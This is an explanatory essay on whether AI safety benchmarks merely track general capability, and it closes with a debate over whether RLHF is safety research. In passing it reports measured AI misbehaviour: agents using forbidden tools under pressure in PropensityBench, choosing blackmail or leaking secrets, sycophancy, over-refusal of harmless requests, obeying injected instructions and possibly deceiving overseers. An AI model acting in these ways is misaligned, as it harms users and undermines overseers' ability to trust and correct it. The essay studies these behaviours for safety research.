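Ren and colleagues first defined every safety score so that a higher number means a safer model. For jailbreaks, they used the share of attacks that fail. For WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons or mount cyberattacks, more correct answers mean a lower score. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, a model scores higher by choosing the answer that does not simply repeat the user's opinion.

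A negative correlation therefore means that more capable models did worse on safety. This convention is easy to miss when comparing studies. If another researcher used the raw share of correct answers on WMDP's biology questions, the correlation for the same models would be +87.5% instead of −87.5%.

The main results for chat models were as follows:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
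|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Quality of replies in conversation, as graded by a language model | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two anonymous models | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral norms in everyday situations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 77.2% |
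| QuALITY | Questions about long passages | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ANLI | Reasoning about sentences chosen to fool earlier models | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| Three jailbreak tests | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −28.4% to −42.8% | −9.2% to −22.5% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's view | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventures | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| WMDP (three subjects) | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −81.1% to −87.5% | −83.0% to −91.1% |

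For the benchmarks with high figures, the two columns differ by less than five points, so the result probably doesn't depend on some quirk of the twelve capability tests. The jailbreak tests are less closely related to compute than to capability, and neither relationship is strong.

Ren and colleagues call every correlation under 40% "low", including strongly negative ones, but it is better to separate weak correlations from strongly negative ones. On CrowS-Pairs, a test of social stereotypes, the correlation with capability was 28.5%, so capability was a poor guide to a model's score. Sycophancy, by contrast, clearly got worse as models became more capable. Both are possible subjects for safety research, but only sycophancy looks like a problem that further progress in capability could aggravate.

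The researchers say their analysis generally does not change much when they use base models. This holds for sycophancy, where the correlation for base models was −65.6%, and roughly holds for TruthfulQA, where it was 69.7%, but it holds less well for jailbreaks. On human-written jailbreak prompts, the correlation was −31.4% for chat models and −79.2% for base models. More capable base models were much more likely to comply, and the training that turns them into chat models seems to have weakened that pattern.

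### Why around half came out high

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. Many of these, like ordinary capability tests, score a model by how many questions it answers correctly.

GPQA and QuALITY are the clearest cases. Safety researchers use them in scalable oversight experiments because the questions are difficult or slow for people to check. But the score is the share of questions the model answers correctly, and does not measure how well anyone supervised it. ETHICS is also largely a test of knowledge, since it measures whether a model can recognise what people consider wrong. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena have no answer key, but people tend to prefer the replies of smarter models.

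Most of the benchmarks with low or negative figures measure what a model tends to do. In MACHIAVELLI, the model chooses actions in text adventures, and the score reflects behavior such as seeking power and harming other characters. A model can identify blackmail as wrong and still choose it when it helps to win the game. WMDP is an exception because it measures knowledge. A model scores better on it by showing less knowledge, so the correlation was bound to be negative, as the researchers acknowledge.

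A small change in the questions can move a benchmark from one group to the other. BBQ tests social bias with two kinds of question. In the ambiguous kind, the text does not contain enough information to settle the answer, so a model that picks someone may be relying on a stereotype. Scores on these questions had a −37.3% correlation with general capability. In the other kind, the text settles the answer and the model mainly has to read carefully, and the correlation was 76.8%. A single "BBQ score" in an overview could refer to either kind.

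The distinction between knowledge and behaviour is useful for a first guess, but Ren and colleagues warn against relying on it without measuring the correlation with capability. All parts of ETHICS test moral knowledge, yet their appendix reports that among chat models the part on utilitarianism correlated with capability at 75.0% and the part on deontology (duties and obligations) at only 38.8%.

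They are harsher about purely verbal arguments. For most areas, they list intuitive reasons for and against doing the research, then give the correlations. On machine ethics, one argument is that smarter systems will be more moral, because intelligence and cooperative behaviour go together in people. Another is that AI may resemble sociopaths, who can understand morality without being moved by it. The second fits the results better, since scores on ETHICS rose with capability while sycophancy got worse. Some intuitive arguments therefore do predict the data, but it is hard to know which ones to trust before anyone has measured the correlations.

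The figure of one half depends on which benchmarks the researchers selected, so it does not necessarily apply to safety research as a whole. With more jailbreak tests and fewer question-and-answer tests, the share would have been smaller.

### Recommendations for benchmark builders

Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new safety benchmark should report its capabilities correlation. This costs little. The developers will normally have tested a range of models already, and capability scores for well-known models are easy to find. *Safe, or Simply Incapable? (2026)*, a benchmark for AI agents that operate phones, includes such figures. Across eight models, general capability had a correlation of 0.906 with one of its measures and only 0.239 with another. (These are Pearson correlations, so they are not directly comparable with the percentages above.)

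They also want researchers to design benchmarks whose scores do not rise with capability. If a test of truthfulness mixes knowledge with honesty, the solution is to build a test of honesty alone. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does this by putting each model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie about a fact, then asking it about the same fact in neutral terms. A model counts as lying if its statement under pressure contradicts its neutral answer, whether or not the neutral answer is right. Across 27 models, the rank correlation with training compute was 87.3% for accuracy and −59.9% for honesty.

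They also advise developers not to announce a safety improvement unless they have made differential progress. Developers should also recheck the correlations as training methods change, because a new kind of fine-tuning could change which safety properties rise with capability.

All this applies to benchmarks that people try to do well on. The researchers' post separates these "hill-climbing" benchmarks from diagnostic ones, which show whether a model has become capable enough to need precautions. A diagnostic test of hacking skill ought to track capability closely, so a high correlation would be no reason to drop it.

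### Leaving to scale what scale will fix

The study also has a view on which problems safety researchers should choose, based on an argument about AI research in general from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Sutton argued that over the previous 70 years, methods that used growing computing power had repeatedly beaten methods built on human expertise. The program that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Many researchers had tried to build in a human understanding of the game, and were dismayed when search won. Sutton found the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

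Ren and colleagues apply this to choosing safety problems. Compute keeps growing, and capability has grown with it. If a benchmark captures a safety property well and its scores rise with capability, later models will probably do better on it even if current ones struggle. A researcher who spends two years on that problem may only produce an improvement that the next generation of models would have brought anyway. Safety researchers should therefore work on problems that will remain or get worse, and the rest "can be left to capabilities researchers" (*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*).

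The post also argues that the issue is urgent because progress could become very fast if AI systems take over much of AI research, and developers may set aside only a small share of their compute for safety. Using that share on goals that amount to making models more intelligent would be a mistake.

Ren and colleagues point out that more capable models are not necessarily safer overall, because they also have more of the hazardous knowledge that WMDP tests for.

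The argument works well for a benchmark like QuALITY, because companies badly want models that understand long documents and will pay for them without help from safety researchers. It is harder to apply when scale only partly explains an improvement. Chat models have also had preference training, and one of the researchers suggests in the comments that RLHF might be expected to make truthfulness rise with capability. If so, leaving truthfulness to scale means relying on developers to keep doing this fine-tuning. The evidence for this is limited, since TruthfulQA already had a correlation of 69.7% among base models, and the same researcher found the differences between base and chat models smaller and less consistent than expected.

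A correlation can also change before the research is finished. According to the post, TruthfulQA seemed less closely related to scale when models were weaker, and sycophancy may change similarly. Someone who began working on sycophancy because of its −66.8% correlation might find a few years later that ordinary progress was now reducing it. The work would still have been worthwhile, because people would have been using sycophantic models in the meantime, but a correlation from one set of models is a fairly weak basis for a long research plan.

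Ren and colleagues write that, ideally, someone would find training methods that make as many safety properties as possible rise with capability, so that each new generation of models is safer by default. If a new method did this for jailbreak resistance, it would be among the most valuable results in the field, and jailbreak benchmarks would then have a high capabilities correlation. Ren and colleagues accept that researchers could then move to other problems. But someone compiling a list of safety research who looked only at the new correlation would remove the topic, including the work that had solved it.

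## What a correlation with capability can and cannot show

A capabilities correlation describes how one set of models scored on one set of tests. Ren and colleagues use it to predict more broadly which safety problems will shrink as models improve. Readers who commented on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* doubted that the correlation could support this prediction, and later studies have tested some of their doubts on newer models.

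### Newer models have also had more safety training

One reader pointed out that the most capable models also tend to be the newest, and that their developers could draw on more safety research. A safety score could then rise with capability even if capability did nothing to improve it. If every company trained each new model harder to refuse criminal requests, scores on a refusal benchmark would correlate strongly with capability. Leaving the problem to capabilities researchers for that reason would mean abandoning the work that had produced the improvement.

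The same reader expected the opposite problem with hazardous knowledge. If developers started removing it from their best models, the negative correlation on WMDP could become positive. Refusals can have a similar effect. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) gave WMDP questions to 53 models and counted refusals as wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of its 1,000 questions, so it may have been marked wrong on many that it could have answered.

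One of the researchers behind the post agreed that a correlation is no evidence of a causal link between capability and a safety property. The correlation depends on the capability tests and the models, and it may not hold for later models or new safety techniques. The researcher defended it as a practical starting point for asking which problems will persist. That is a fair defence, but the researcher has conceded a lot, because a forecast about future models needs some reason to think the pattern will continue.

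The overlap between capability and date is large. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study of what AI services cost for their quality, reports a rank correlation of 0.880 between capability and release date across 757 models. The usual way to allow for a third variable is a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two quantities would track each other among models of the same date:

partial correlation = (r_cs − r_cd × r_sd) / √((1 − r_cd²) × (1 − r_sd²))

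Here r_cs is the correlation between capability and safety, r_cd between capability and date, and r_sd between safety and date. Suppose r_cd is 0.88 and a safety benchmark has a correlation of 0.80 with capability. The partial correlation is then 0.54 if the benchmark's correlation with date is 0.70, but only 0.34 if it is 0.80. A few dozen models are too few to reliably distinguish 0.70 from 0.80, so the partial correlation will be quite uncertain.

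Capability is still more than a proxy for release date. In Zhu's data on frontier models, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the leading capability factor. Adjusting every benchmark for date reduced that factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. The share fell further, by 24.1 points, when each base model was counted once instead of once per configuration. Models released at about the same time therefore still differ in general capability, and an analyst can use those differences.

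Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, used a regression to try to separate the effects of model size, release date and model family on safety. They gave 72 models control of a simulated hospital robot and issued 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. On average, the models violated medical ethics in 54.4% of cases. Among models with downloadable weights, size and release date were the main predictors of safety. Newer models tend to be more capable than older ones of the same size, so the effect of date could be partly an effect of capability, which would weaken the support it gives to the reader's objection.

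A cleaner part of the same study compared 14 models that developers had fine-tuned for medicine with the general-purpose models they started from. The extra training brought no significant overall gain in safety. Comparing a model with the one it was fine-tuned from keeps most other things constant, and is probably the best available way to handle the problem of dates. For older data, base models offer a partial check because they have had no preference training. MT-Bench had a correlation of 64.2% with capability even among Ren and colleagues' base models, so safety training cannot fully explain the benchmark's correlation with capability.

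The objection matters most when someone uses a high correlation to decide what to stop working on. It matters less when someone wants to know whether a company could have raised its score just by releasing its next model, because that model will normally be more capable and have had more safety training.

### How the choice of models moves the figure

The reader also warned that someone could deliberately lower a benchmark's correlation with capability by choosing models that had received particular safety treatments. A researcher can also get a misleading figure unintentionally by testing the models that are easiest to obtain.

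Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, show how large the effect can be. They ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. R-Judge has a model judge whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys instructions an attacker has hidden in the material it reads, though only five models completed AgentDojo. AgentHarm gives the agent harmful tasks with several steps. To measure capability, they gave the models the same 500 MMLU questions and 198 GPQA science questions.

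They later tested 20 more models on the two capability tests and on two other measures of safety. One was how often a model avoided blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios, and the other was how well it resisted jailbreaks. Several correlations changed as the number of models grew:

| Pair of measures | Fewer models | More models |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising harmless records (R-Judge) and safety on AgentHarm | −0.64 (7 models) | +0.02 (18) |
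| Recognising harmless records (R-Judge) and MMLU | +0.85 (9) | +0.16 (20) |
| Avoiding blackmail or leaks and capability | −0.44 (21) | −0.16 (40) |
| Resisting jailbreaks and capability | +0.08 (21) | +0.34 (41) |

Among seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless behaviour seemed to be worse at avoiding harm themselves, but this trade-off vanished with 18 models. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The lower two rows are harder to interpret because the uncertainty range for each change includes zero.

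Even a sample of 18 models provides fewer than 18 independent pieces of evidence, because a developer often reuses its data and training methods and its models tend to resemble one another. The correlation was +0.02 in the full sample, but it ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 when Wang and colleagues left out one developer at a time. A result that depends this much on a single developer should not guide research plans.

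The researchers replied on the forum that correlations make most sense among models built with the same mix of techniques, or even within one model family. An earlier draft of their paper had given this idea more space. Restricting the comparison this way would deal with much of the confounding, but it leaves very few models to compare. In the enlarged sample, the correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks was +0.64 among eight OpenAI models and +0.80 among five Qwen models, but −0.40 within each of the Meta, Google and Mistral groups, which had four models each. On avoiding blackmail and leaks, the four Mistral models had a correlation of −1.00, but four models can appear in only 24 orders, so two unrelated rankings will match exactly or be exact opposites one time in twelve.

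A workable compromise is to group models by type of training while including many developers. The sample should also cover a wide range of capability, because a correlation is hard to detect among models of similar capability.

Ren and colleagues mostly left out closed models. On the hospital robot test, the median violation rate was 23.7% for closed models and 72.8% for open ones. Adding closed models to a sample could therefore raise a safety benchmark's correlation with capability considerably, if they are also the most capable models in it.

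### The size of the gain

Another reader asked what the researchers meant by "slope", which appeared in one of their figures but not in their methods. For an ordinary (Pearson) correlation r and a straight line fitted to the scores,

slope = r × (standard deviation of safety scores / standard deviation of capability scores)

Given the correlation, the slope adds information only about how spread out the scores are. The reader suggested reporting that spread directly or reporting only the slope.

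Two safety tests can have the same correlation with capability even if scores rise much more with capability on one than on the other. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 for both tests, but scores have a standard deviation of 15 points on test A and 1 point on test B. A model whose capability is one standard deviation higher will typically score 13.5 points more on A but only 0.9 points more on B. If a new safety technique adds 5 points to either test, a developer could get the same gain on A from a modest increase in capability, about 0.37 standard deviations. On B, it would take more than five standard deviations, so the technique has done something that a better model would not have done by itself.

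One of the researchers largely agreed, and said they had focused on correlations to have one standard measure for every benchmark. The researcher added that scores can also be close together for reasons unrelated to a benchmark's quality.

One such reason is that the test has become too easy. Desai and colleagues dropped four of their 56 benchmarks because the best model led the median by less than 5% of the scoring range. The slope on such a test is shallow because models already score near the top, and a new technique could not show much improvement either. A shallow slope is therefore encouraging only if models can still score higher.

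### What a low correlation can hide

Ren and colleagues caution that a low correlation with capability does not necessarily mean a benchmark is good. A benchmark that scored models by tossing a coin would have a correlation near zero and would pass their test for a distinct safety measure. Real benchmarks can also have low correlations because of flaws that are harder to notice.

R-Judge shows how the choice of score can produce one. It contains 571 records, of which 301 are unsafe, and its headline score is called F1. F1 combines recall, the share of unsafe records that the model flags, with precision, the share of flagged records that really are unsafe:

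F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Consider a program that answers "unsafe" every time without reading anything. It flags every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision is the share of all records that are unsafe, π, which is 301/571 or 0.527. Substituting these values gives

F1 = 2π / (1 + π) = 1.054 / 1.527 = 0.690

Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues scored did worse than this, although all five could partly tell safe records from unsafe ones. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records, the most of any model, but its F1 was only 0.702.

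F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, while specificity, the share of harmless records that a model recognises as harmless, had a correlation of only 0.16. But a program that always answered "harmless" would get full marks on specificity. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's success rates on harmless and unsafe records, would give 0.5 both to that program and to one that always answered "unsafe". It is a more sensible score than specificity here, even though it tracks capability more closely, with a correlation of 0.71. Anyone proposing a benchmark with a low correlation should also report what a fixed answer would score.

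AgentHarm has a different weakness. It scores how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails looks as safe as one that refuses. Llama 3.1 8B had the best safety score of the 18 models, 0.89, but it was also among the weakest on GPQA and recognised only 4% of harmless records on R-Judge. It may have refused often, or it may not have been capable enough to complete the tasks. More capable models might refuse more often but also do more harm when they comply, and these effects could cancel out and leave a correlation near zero.

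There is some evidence that AgentHarm measures more than a lack of capability. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between its safety score and resistance to jailbreaks. Both tests concern compliance with harmful requests, so their results should agree. This kind of agreement is better evidence of quality than a low correlation with MMLU, which random scores could also produce. The estimate is still rough, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97 after allowing for similarities between models from the same developer.

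#### PropensityBench

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) measures what agents choose to do under pressure. Each scenario gives an agent a task and two tools that could complete it. The instructions forbid one tool and explain the damage it would do. The permitted tool always returns an error, and the agent receives up to twelve increasingly insistent messages about matters such as deadlines or lost revenue. The propensity score is the share of scenarios in which the agent uses the forbidden tool.

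Across 12 models, the scores ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both strong models at the time. The correlation with the models' Chatbot Arena ratings was about 0.10. The paper is inconsistent about whether higher-rated models were slightly safer or slightly less safe, but a correlation so close to zero would mean little either way.

Sehwag and colleagues conclude that general capability is largely decoupled from the tendency to misbehave. Strong models do differ widely in that tendency, which suggests that capability alone is a poor guide to it. But the correlation is weak support for such a general claim. With 12 independent models, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about −0.50 to 0.64, so the data are compatible with a fairly strong relationship in either direction.

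The choice of capability measure is also open to question. Ren and colleagues treated Arena ratings as an alignment measure and found that they tracked capability, while Sehwag and colleagues used them to measure capability. *The Price of Intelligence* gives some support to the second use, since its capability scale correlated at 0.70 with Arena rank across 69 models. Even so, two studies can get different "capabilities correlations" because one uses as a capability measure what the other uses as a safety measure.

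#### An audit of harmful refusal

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) asked whether a well-known group of tests measures one thing, a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Four of the datasets in HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run from Stanford, might plausibly measure this tendency. On three of them, models passed 92% to 94% of the items on average. When almost every model passes almost every item, the ranking depends on a few items, and that alone may make its correlation with anything else low.

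Only HarmBench, with an average pass rate of 67%, still separated the AI models well enough to study. Stewart and colleagues took the results of 81 AI models on 398 items and held back a fifth of those results. They compared statistical models that assigned each AI model a single refusal ability with others that assigned it several. The best single-ability model had a prediction error (log-loss) of 0.322. The error fell to 0.258 with separate abilities for direct requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

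The copyright items stood out most. Whether a model can reproduce a book depends largely on what it memorised in training, which has little to do with how readily it refuses requests. An average over all the items therefore mixes two properties that could correlate quite differently with capability. The audit did not measure those correlations, but it gives a good reason to calculate one for each group of items before quoting one for the whole benchmark.

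The mixture also affected comparisons between companies. Among models with the same overall refusal ability, those from OpenAI and Anthropic differed noticeably on 13 items. When the researchers scored the three kinds of request separately, only one item still showed a noticeable difference. Much of the apparent difference between developers may have come from averaging different kinds of request, although the separate scores could also have absorbed some real differences.

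### Which tests rank models alike

A benchmark's correlation with capability is easier to interpret alongside its correlations with other safety tests. If two tests of bias both measure bias, they should rank models similarly, and each should agree less with a test of mathematics than with the other. Psychologists call these checks convergent and discriminant validity, and use them to examine construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is said to measure.

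Desai and colleagues applied both checks to 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure, ran them on 53 models from 31 families, and set aside eight benchmarks that gave unreliable rankings. Among benchmarks of the same concept, those for capability agreed with one another much better than those for safety, by 0.29 on average. A weak correlation between two safety benchmarks does not necessarily mean that either is flawed, since a word like "bias" can cover several things.

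Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another. This supports Ren and colleagues' general finding, but the average absolute correlation with capability tests was only 0.04 higher than with tests of other safety concepts. Privacy and unsafe behaviour had strong negative correlations with capability, so these problems seem to get worse as models improve.

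Desai and colleagues repeated the analysis on 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released from then on. The margin was 0.04 in the older group and 0.06 in the newer one, so the pattern is not just a product of comparing old models with new ones, although each group still spans a range of dates.

Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless requests that looked dangerous, a fault known as over-refusal. The average correlation between scores on refusal and over-refusal tests was −0.42, with both scored so that higher is better. A developer can raise a model's score on a refusal benchmark by making it refuse more readily, without making it more capable or better at recognising danger. Refusal benchmarks may therefore have a low correlation with capability and still be easy to game, so they need to be paired with an over-refusal test.

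The researchers also looked at answers to individual questions. For each pair of tests, they fitted one statistical model that gave an AI system a single ability for both tests and another that gave it a separate ability for each. They then compared how well the two models predicted answers they had held back, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Using separate abilities improved predictions by 0.012 for an ethics test paired with a capability test, the same as for two capability tests, and by 0.062 for a refusal test paired with an over-refusal test.

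The bias benchmark BBQ shows why a test can track capability without anyone intending it to. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy resembled rankings on reasoning tests more than those on other bias tests.

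DecodingTrust-Fair has models predict whether a person of a given age, education, race and gender earns more than $50,000 a year, then penalises differences between groups. A model that has learned more about real inequality may give more unequal answers and get a worse score. Scores correlate negatively with knowledge, but this does not show that knowledge makes models less fair.

#### The effect of scoring format

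Whether two benchmarks share a format can predict their correlation better than whether they test the same concept. Desai and colleagues examined what best predicted the correlation between any two of the tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. The formats were multiple-choice questions, free answers that must match a reference exactly, and free answers that a language model judges. In their regression, sharing a format had a coefficient of 0.275 and sharing a concept had a coefficient of 0.138. When they distinguished only between tests judged by a language model and all others, the coefficient for format was 0.526 and concept no longer helped predict the correlation. One multiple-choice refusal test ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like other refusal tests.

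A safety benchmark's correlation with capability may partly reflect the test's format. Many capability benchmarks are multiple-choice, as are the versions of TruthfulQA and BBQ that researchers often use, so some of the correlation between them may come from a general skill at answering multiple-choice questions. Conversely, jailbreak tests may look distinct from capability partly because a language model grades them. A benchmark builder could check for this effect by writing the same questions in two formats and calculating each version's correlation with capability.

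#### Three dimensions of safety

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, gave eight safety benchmarks to 192 models and used the 134 with complete results to look for common factors. A single safety factor explained 47% of the variance between models, and three factors, which the researchers named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%.

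Truthfulness and refusal strictness had a correlation of 0.01, so how readily a model refuses harmful requests is almost no help in predicting how truthful it is. Contextual harm was more closely related to refusal strictness, at 0.65. The two benchmarks behind contextual harm both score answers with a simple text match, and the findings on format suggest that this could be part of what they have in common. Benchmark names were also an imperfect guide to which benchmarks group together. Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse, grouped with TruthfulQA rather than with the main refusal tests.

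The label "safety" covers at least three largely separate properties, so whether it rises with capability has no single answer. If someone averages these benchmarks into one safety score, its correlation with capability will depend mostly on how many tests of each kind they included.

### A checklist for reading or reporting a correlation

- **Number and range of models.** List every model and say how the analyst chose it. Several dozen is a reasonable aim, from weak models to the current frontier. If the aim is to forecast what will happen at the frontier, check whether the pattern also holds among the stronger half.
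- **Developer clustering.** Give the number of developers as well as the number of models. Recalculate the correlation with each developer left out in turn, and publish the lowest and highest results.
- **Intervals.** If models were independent, an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% interval of roughly −0.41 to 0.91 with 7 models, 0.04 to 0.78 with 18, and 0.26 to 0.68 with 50. To allow for clustering, draw whole developers at random with replacement, recalculate the correlation, and repeat thousands of times.
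- **Type of training.** Analyse base models and chat models separately, and separate out models with special treatments such as unlearning. Where possible, compare a fine-tuned model with the model it came from. Give release dates so that others can adjust for them.
- **Slope as well as correlation.** Plot the safety scores against capability and state how many points a typical increase in capability adds. Show the top of the scale on the same plot, so that readers can see whether a shallow slope means that capability hardly helps or that most models already have nearly full marks.

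## Deciding about preference fine-tuning and instruction-following

Preference fine-tuning is probably the most disputed area. People's preferences between chatbots tend to follow general capability, so going by that correlation alone would exclude most of the area from AI safety research. But some of the researchers who developed RLHF did so because they thought it would help people control much more powerful systems, and a correlation among chatbots is weak evidence about whether they were right.

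In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), Paul Christiano defended the RLHF work he did at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. The post appeared about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The post and its comments cover most of the arguments for and against treating RLHF as safety research.

### Christiano's defence of RLHF

Christiano thinks the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people rate its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, then train it to take the actions they rate highly. He never expected the simplest version to be enough. People often can't tell what an action will lead to, and a system might behave well until it can act against its overseers, then do so too quickly for anyone to stop it.

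Before 2017, however, most of the machine-learning researchers Christiano talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical for more mundane reasons, so they took little interest in these deeper difficulties. He wanted to get the basic method working so that people would start trying to solve them.

He argues that researchers will struggle to make progress on harder alignment problems without first solving the basic ones. Few people will care that RLHF can't solve some speculative problem if nobody has built an RLHF system or seen the problem occur. Researchers can also learn more about how the method fails by studying a real system than by arguing about an imaginary one.

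Several more ambitious proposals use the same parts as RLHF. In debate, AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, and in recursive reward modelling, AI assistants help people evaluate work that is too difficult for them to judge alone. Like RLHF, both learn a reward from an overseer who can give only limited feedback. Christiano adds that researchers need practice in turning theory into working systems. If the safety community avoided every problem whose solution made AI more useful, it would have little engineering experience when it needed to build something harder.

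In the same post, Christiano writes that improving or studying RLHF is not "automatically 'alignment'", and that each project needs an argument that it helps address an important failure. By that standard, a higher win rate for a chatbot would not qualify by itself. The projects he favours include preventing failures that are too rare or too dangerous to train on directly, getting correct answers where people can't easily judge them, and fixing cases where a model seems to have information but doesn't give it to the user.

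Christiano's defence works best for the period it describes. In 2017 it was unclear whether people could provide enough feedback to train a useful system, so finding out was a real contribution. Nobody now doubts that they can, so a 2026 paper with a slightly better preference loss needs some other justification. Christiano also concedes that debate and similar methods turned out to need models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. Safety researchers could have worked on something else while they waited for companies to develop RLHF, and he finds this the most compelling argument that the early work had little impact.

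### ChatGPT and the $10 billion estimate

Critics say RLHF made AI more useful and profitable, and so brought dangerous capabilities closer. Christiano replied that RLHF was not yet very important to companies' income. He thought that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that developers would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially.

Oliver Habryka, who commented on the post, found this hard to reconcile with the success of ChatGPT, since RLHF was roughly the only thing that distinguished it from GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities research as an investment on the order of $10 billion, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF.

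Christiano thought that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, at a time when the public had not noticed how good language models had become. People would have found out anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4.

Habryka and Christiano were closer than they first appeared. Habryka was comparing his $10 billion figure with total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, which makes it an increase of 2% to 5%, and Christiano said he would probably accept an increase of that size. Christiano estimated that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later without the release of ChatGPT, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. These are all guesses, and they concern ChatGPT as a whole. Christiano thought all his work on RLHF and language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

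They disagreed mainly over whether imitation would have produced nearly as good a product. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved erratically when it came out in early 2023. He believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF and called the result "economically unviable". Another commenter replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not.

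OpenAI's own experiments provide better evidence. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with a 175-billion-parameter model that had learned only by imitating contractors' answers, and people preferred InstructGPT's answers about 73% of the time. These preferences don't measure commercial demand, but a margin of nearly three to one makes it hard to argue that imitation worked almost as well. Habryka has the stronger case on this point, although it doesn't follow that RLHF accounts for most of ChatGPT's success.

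A third commenter suspected that RLHF improves a model's best answers only modestly and does more to reduce how often it gives bad ones. Companies may care more about the bad answers when they decide whether to release a product. If so, RLHF's safety benefit was also its commercial benefit, because a company can sell a chatbot that rarely gives embarrassing answers.

#### Would developers have done it anyway?

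Habryka doubted that RLHF was inevitable. Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused lab he knew of that had set up its own RLHF pipeline between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and it employed many of the same people. Christiano replied that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good. Habryka did not think this proved much, because Schulman was also partly motivated by safety.

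The argument also weakens Christiano's defence. If other people would soon have done the same work, the early research did little harm but also little good. Christiano answers that an early start was valuable because it let researchers move on to the next problem. That is reasonable, but an early start also brings products and investment forward, so he has to show that safety research gained more from it than capability research did.

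He tries to do this with a further argument about delay. He argues that if developers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated what language models could do, and progress would have been more abrupt once they found out. He also thinks most useful safety work will happen when researchers can study systems that are close to dangerous, so time gained earlier is worth less. This depends on a forecast about when safety research becomes productive. Someone who thinks governments or researchers could have made good use of a few extra years will reject it.

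None of this settles whether RLHF is safety research, because a project can address a real safety problem and still do more harm than good by speeding up AI. A funder needs to weigh those effects, but someone compiling a list of safety research can include the work and note the objection.

### Whether RLHF hides problems

RLHF trains a model to avoid behaviour that looks bad to the people judging it. Some harmful behaviour looks fine to them, so a model could seem safe while its worst faults went unnoticed. Developers might then feel less need to look for a deeper solution.

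Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or use weak overseers to train a model and stronger ones to check it. He expects this to produce more realistic examples of models misleading their overseers. He also doubts that leaving superficial problems unsolved would force anyone to find deep solutions, because developers would use other quick fixes instead.

His reply is convincing for researchers inside AI companies, who can compare a model before and after training. People outside usually see only the finished model, unless the developer has released the weights of both versions. The best-documented example of the problem is sycophancy, which people may reward without noticing when they judge answers. But researchers have been able to study sycophancy partly because developers used RLHF so widely, roughly as Christiano predicted.

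The objection Christiano takes most seriously is that no approach based on human evaluation can work for very powerful systems, so a first step in that direction has little value and treating it as progress misleads the field. He agrees that this would be a powerful argument if its premise were true, but he doesn't accept the premise. He argues that most of the expected difficulties arise only after AI reaches human level, and that it is unclear how long after. He considers it an open empirical question whether models will learn to deceive their overseers despite simple countermeasures, and thinks the existing arguments make this plausible but not 90% likely.

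### InstructGPT as alignment and as capability

InstructGPT is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows clearly why the same experiment can count as both alignment and capability research. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. They used about 13,000 prompts for the imitation stage and 31,000 for reinforcement learning, in addition to the prompts for the reward model. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the researchers tested the models on prompts from customers whose data wasn't in the training set.

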